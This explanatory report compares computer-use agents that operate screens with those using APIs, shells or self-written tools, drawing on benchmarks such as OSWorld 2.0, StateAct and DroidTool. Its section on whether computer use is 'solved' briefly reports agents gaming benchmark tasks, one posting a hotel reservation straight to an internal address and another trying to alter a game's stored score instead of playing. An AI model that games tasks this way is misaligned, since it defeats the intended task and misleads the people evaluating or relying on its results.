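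There are three forecasts: models will operate the screen well enough for every task, programmatic tools will cover every task, or agents will keep using both.

### Will the screen be enough?

Nearly all software for people already has a GUI, and each new model can use it a little better without anybody writing new tools. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured this progress across three Claude models. It gave agents 300 tasks in the code editor VS Code, such as fixing bugs, rebuilding a web page from a picture and changing the editor's settings. One version of each agent had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other could also edit files and run shell commands through function calls.

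| Model | Screen only | With file editing and shell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The screen-only score more than doubled in the seven months to May 2025, but the gap narrowed by only 7.2 points. At that pace, closing it would take about eight more model generations, though three old models are a weak basis for a forecast. The 20-step limit per task also hurt the screen-only agents more, since they need more steps.

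The gap depended heavily on the kind of work. On short function-completion exercises, agents scored 25% through the screen and 100% with file editing. On tasks such as changing settings, refactoring and debugging, Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% through the screen and 38.3% with the extra tools.

In November 2026, the same two researchers reported near parity in a very different setting. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, tested agents on embodied AI, which concerns perceiving and acting in physical surroundings. They built programs that show a place or a video on the screen and provide controls for moving around or selecting things. They then offered the same operations to the same model as text functions:

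| Task | API | GUI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a place described in words | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Find a destination by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark an object's working part in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark the objects in a video that match a description | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Each row uses a different measure on a scale from 0 to 100, so scores can be compared only within a row. No difference exceeded four points, and the GUI scored higher on two of the four tasks. The researchers expect any sufficiently capable agent to do equally well through either interface, although one may remain more efficient.

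This is good evidence that operating a screen no longer has to make an agent much less accurate. But both interfaces offered the same operations, and the screens were designed for these tasks. Ordinary software has APIs with missing functions and screens with pop-ups, nested menus and tiny controls. The tasks also depend on what a place or video looks like, so they favor a model that is good with images. Matching 3,000 invoices to payments could easily give a different result.

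Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company NeoCognition. They report that the strongest agents on it succeed about as often through GUIs as through APIs, or more often.

Agents can already complete most short desktop tasks using only the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, working without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for code, at 86.0% in August 2026. The best agent of any kind scored 90.2%. However, an agent without a separate code channel can still open a terminal on the screen and type commands, so the 86.0% may include some programmatic work.

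### How far have scores risen on long tasks?

Long workflows leave more room for improvement. On *OSWorld 2.0*, later agents have done much better than Claude Opus 4.8, the best in June 2026:

| Agent | Partial credit | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

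The Opus 5 figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, and the Sai and Fable 5.1 figures come from a leaderboard kept by Steel, a company that runs browsers for agents. Neither leaderboard gives a strictly fair ranking. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and Simular, which reported its own score, helped create the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra was also faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with simulated delays, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

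These scores don't show that agents need only the screen, because *OSWorld 2.0* lets agents use code, and some rely on it heavily. A model could raise its score by getting better at programming without getting better at operating a GUI.

### Is computer use "solved"?

People disagree about how much remains to be done, even when they look at the same progress. Furze wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had "for the most part" solved computer use. Furze, a consultant and author who teaches people to use AI, uses a browser agent to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration.

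Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued that agents mostly avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite in one *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address its pages used internally, and sent the reservation there directly. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's stored score instead of playing the game.

Steelman Labs argues that agents do this because they can't operate interfaces as well as people can. On WebGames, a set of small browser tasks that test reactions and motor control, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models far less often. An agent that takes a screenshot, thinks and then clicks will miss whatever happens between the screenshot and the click. The company proposes using a fast, separate model to control the mouse and keyboard while a larger model plans.

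Part of this argument is out of date. It cites the 20.6% completion rate as the best result, but Fable 5.1 has since doubled that, even if the two runs aren't strictly comparable. Steelman Labs also says agents bypassed the intended method in most tasks, but the benchmark's researchers found this in only about a third of the runs they checked.

A bypass also doesn't prove that the agent couldn't have used the screen, since it may have chosen code because code is often quicker. The argument is stronger for games, video and anything else that moves while the model is processing.

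Furze's experience shows that current agents can be useful for everyday work, but Furze reports no failure rate. Furze also runs Claude Code on a computer that holds all of Furze's files, so the results don't come from screen control alone. Work that nobody checks can't be called "solved" if the best reported agent still leaves more than half of long workflows unfinished or partly wrong.

Several companies have a commercial interest in this debate. Steelman Labs is developing its own model for operating GUIs. Simular sells Sai, and Yutori sells Navigator n2, a model that appears on the company's own *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. On the other side, Reflex sells tools that generate APIs. This doesn't make their measurements wrong, but each company chose which tasks and comparisons to publish.

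### Will programmatic tools cover everything?

Until recently, somebody had to write each tool by hand, so small or old applications rarely got one. Coding agents have made this much easier. CLI-Anything, for example, has a coding agent study an application's source code and write a command layer for it.

Generated layers can still have large gaps, as the CLI-Anything skills did in the 440-task study by Zhou and colleagues. The researchers could use the test's verifiers to find the gaps, but someone using the tool at work has no comparable way to find what is missing.

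A programming framework can also generate an API along with the application. Reflex used endpoints generated this way in its cost comparison, where the API agent made 8 calls and the GUI agent took 53 steps. Generating the API removes most of the integration work for new software built in such a framework, but it doesn't help with older software, such as a 20-year-old accounting program.

### Agents that write their own tools

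Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, describe DroidTool, in which agents make tools for phone apps. The tools are Python functions that read or change an app's stored data and settings. For a notes app, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A design agent reads a document explaining where the app stores its notes, and proposes tools to create, read, update and delete them.
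2. Another agent specifies each tool's inputs, outputs and storage location.
3. A third agent writes the code, and a program checks that it fits the specification.
4. A testing agent plans a sequence in which one tool prepares the conditions for the next. It creates a note, reads it back and deletes it.
5. If a test fails, a repair agent corrects the code and the tests run again. Only tools that pass become available to the phone agent.

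The order of the tests matters because a tool for deleting notes can't be tested on an empty list. With these linked tests, 113 of 121 proposed tools passed, compared with only 82 when each tool was tested separately on an Android emulator.

The researchers tested the tools on 335 tasks in 29 apps, using Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout:

| Agent | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GUI only | 74.7% | 8.13 |
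| GUI and written guidance from practice | 71.4% | 8.31 |
| GUI and command line | 77.0% | 7.83 |
| GUI and self-written tools | 79.2% | 6.50 |

The self-written tools raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points over the GUI alone and cut the number of steps by a fifth. They beat the general command line by only 2.2 points, which could be partly chance given how much results varied between runs.

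Unreliable tools hurt the agent's performance surprisingly little. When Lee and colleagues tested the tools only against imitation interfaces, 25% of the agent's later tool calls failed, compared with 10% after the linked tests. The agent still completed 78.6% of the tasks, probably because it could go back to the screen when a tool failed, which an agent without screen access could not have done.

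DroidTool still depends on people to document where each app keeps its data. It also works through Android Debug Bridge, a developer connection that is off by default on ordinary phones. Phones normally prevent one app from reading another's private data, so a method that works in an emulator may not be available to an assistant on someone's own phone.

### Working on stored data instead of the screen

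An agent may not need an API if it can find the application's data. *StateAct*, from Salesforce's AI researchers, uses the model's knowledge of common programs and searches the disk to find where an application stores its files, settings or database. The main agent, which has no mouse or keyboard, then reads and edits them with shell commands and Python. When it can't find a way to do something through stored data, it delegates to a screen specialist, and a browser specialist handles websites. In one run, StateAct's final checker found that only 8 of 14 imported events had reached the calendar.

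On *OSWorld 2.0*, this design raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its partial-credit score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The average cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. Output tokens fell by only 55%, so most of the saving must have come from lower input costs, for example from fewer screenshots.

The main agent called the screen specialist in only 28 of the 108 tasks and in 1.1% of its own steps. These figures understate the GUI's importance. Counting the specialist's own turns raises its share to about 11%. The browser specialist also clicks on web pages, although it finds elements through the page's code rather than by their screen position.

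Opus 4.8 earned 45.9% partial credit with only a shell, compared with 54.8% in the benchmark's ordinary harness. The shell version also lacked a browser specialist and a checker, so the missing screen explains only part of the difference. Still, direct access to files didn't make up for these losses.

Better access to data also doesn't help an agent that misunderstands the task. In *StateAct*, wrong reasoning or misread instructions were the main cause of failure in 38 of the 79 tasks that the agent didn't fully complete. A checker reviewed 76 incomplete or incorrect results and approved 68 of them. It could find a missing file, but it approved so many largely because it tended to repeat the agent's misreading of the source material.

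### Interfaces that developers offer to agents

Software makers can also publish functions specifically for agents and assistants. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let a web page offer its functions to visiting agents. A calendar website could then provide `create_event` alongside its usual form. Apple's App Intents lets developers declare actions in their apps that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run, and Android has a similar system, AppFunctions.

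These systems avoid two weaknesses of tools that agents write themselves. The developer knows how the application works, and the function can keep the application's own checks, which an agent would skip by editing the database directly. WebMCP could also work in the page where the user is already logged in, so the user could see the result there.

But a common standard doesn't by itself produce complete coverage. Developers still have to choose which functions to expose, describe them and keep them working. A shop might offer a function for searching its products but none for cancelling a subscription. The programmatic forecast would come true only if developers exposed nearly everything users can do on screen, including settings that few users ask an agent to change.

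### Will agents keep using both?

The evidence so far fits this forecast best, although agents may do a shrinking share of their work through the screen. The three main arguments for it aren't equally strong.

One argument for hybrids is that some information exists only in stored data and some only on the screen. This argument is strongest for log files and settings that no window displays. It is weaker when a GUI agent can find the missing information with another action. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may not reveal whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, but the agent can click the cell to find out.

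An agent working through scripts can't check whether two labels in a chart overlap until some program draws the chart. Even then, it may not need to operate the GUI. It could run a command to turn the document into an image, then look at the image. *StateAct*'s main agent has a tool for viewing image files. The GUI is harder to avoid when the agent has to drag something across a canvas or close a dialog that no script can control.

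How much this matters depends on the task. *WeaveBench* can't settle the question because it includes only tasks that need both interfaces. *StateAct* provides evidence from tasks without that requirement. It kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent and replaced only the screen specialist, which also used a Claude model, with its own much weaker 31-billion-parameter model. On four benchmarks of mostly shorter tasks, the score changed by about two points or less, but on *OSWorld 2.0*, partial credit fell from 61.6% to 43.2%.

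The main agent used the screen specialist in very few of its steps, yet its score fell by 18.4 points with a weaker specialist. A long workflow can depend on one awkward dialog box, so even a rarely used interface can determine whether the task succeeds. This counts against the forecast that tools will soon make the screen unnecessary.

### Equal success at different prices

Another argument for keeping both is that a GUI agent may need more steps than an API agent even when both succeed. Even a GUI agent that never made a mistake might have to read dozens of screens to copy 500 rows between two programs, while a script copies them in one step. Better models can reduce errors and the price of processing each screenshot, but some of the extra steps come from the interface itself.

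The results from *StateAct* support this argument, because its agent scored higher and cost about a ninth as much. But the harness also changed how the agent manages its memory and divides up its work, so the results don't show how much of the saving comes from avoiding the screen.

As models get cheaper, building an integration for a rare task becomes harder to justify, because the task must run more times before the integration pays for itself. Cheaper models and tools that agents write themselves may therefore change which tasks agents do through the screen, without making either interface disappear.

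### Vendors that don't want to cooperate

Software makers may also have reasons not to expose their functions. A shop that earns money from advertisements wants people to see its pages. A company that sells several connected products may not want to make it easy for customers to move their data to a competitor.

*The Case for GUI Agents* (Li, 2026) argues that depending on APIs means accepting the rules of established companies with "walled gardens", while a GUI agent can get around those rules. Li is the chief executive of Simular, so Li has a commercial interest in this argument. Li estimates that coding agents can handle about 80% of the most common, predictable tasks, but cites no measurement. Li recommends using the terminal where possible and the GUI where necessary, in effect predicting that hybrids will last.

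Amazon's actions support the claim that some companies will resist outside agents, but they also show the limits of Li's remedy. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and took Perplexity to court even though people can use its store through an ordinary screen. A vendor that refuses to provide an API may also block agents from using its GUI. GUI agents are a more reliable option for software that a company runs on its own computers, where a missing API usually means that nobody built one.
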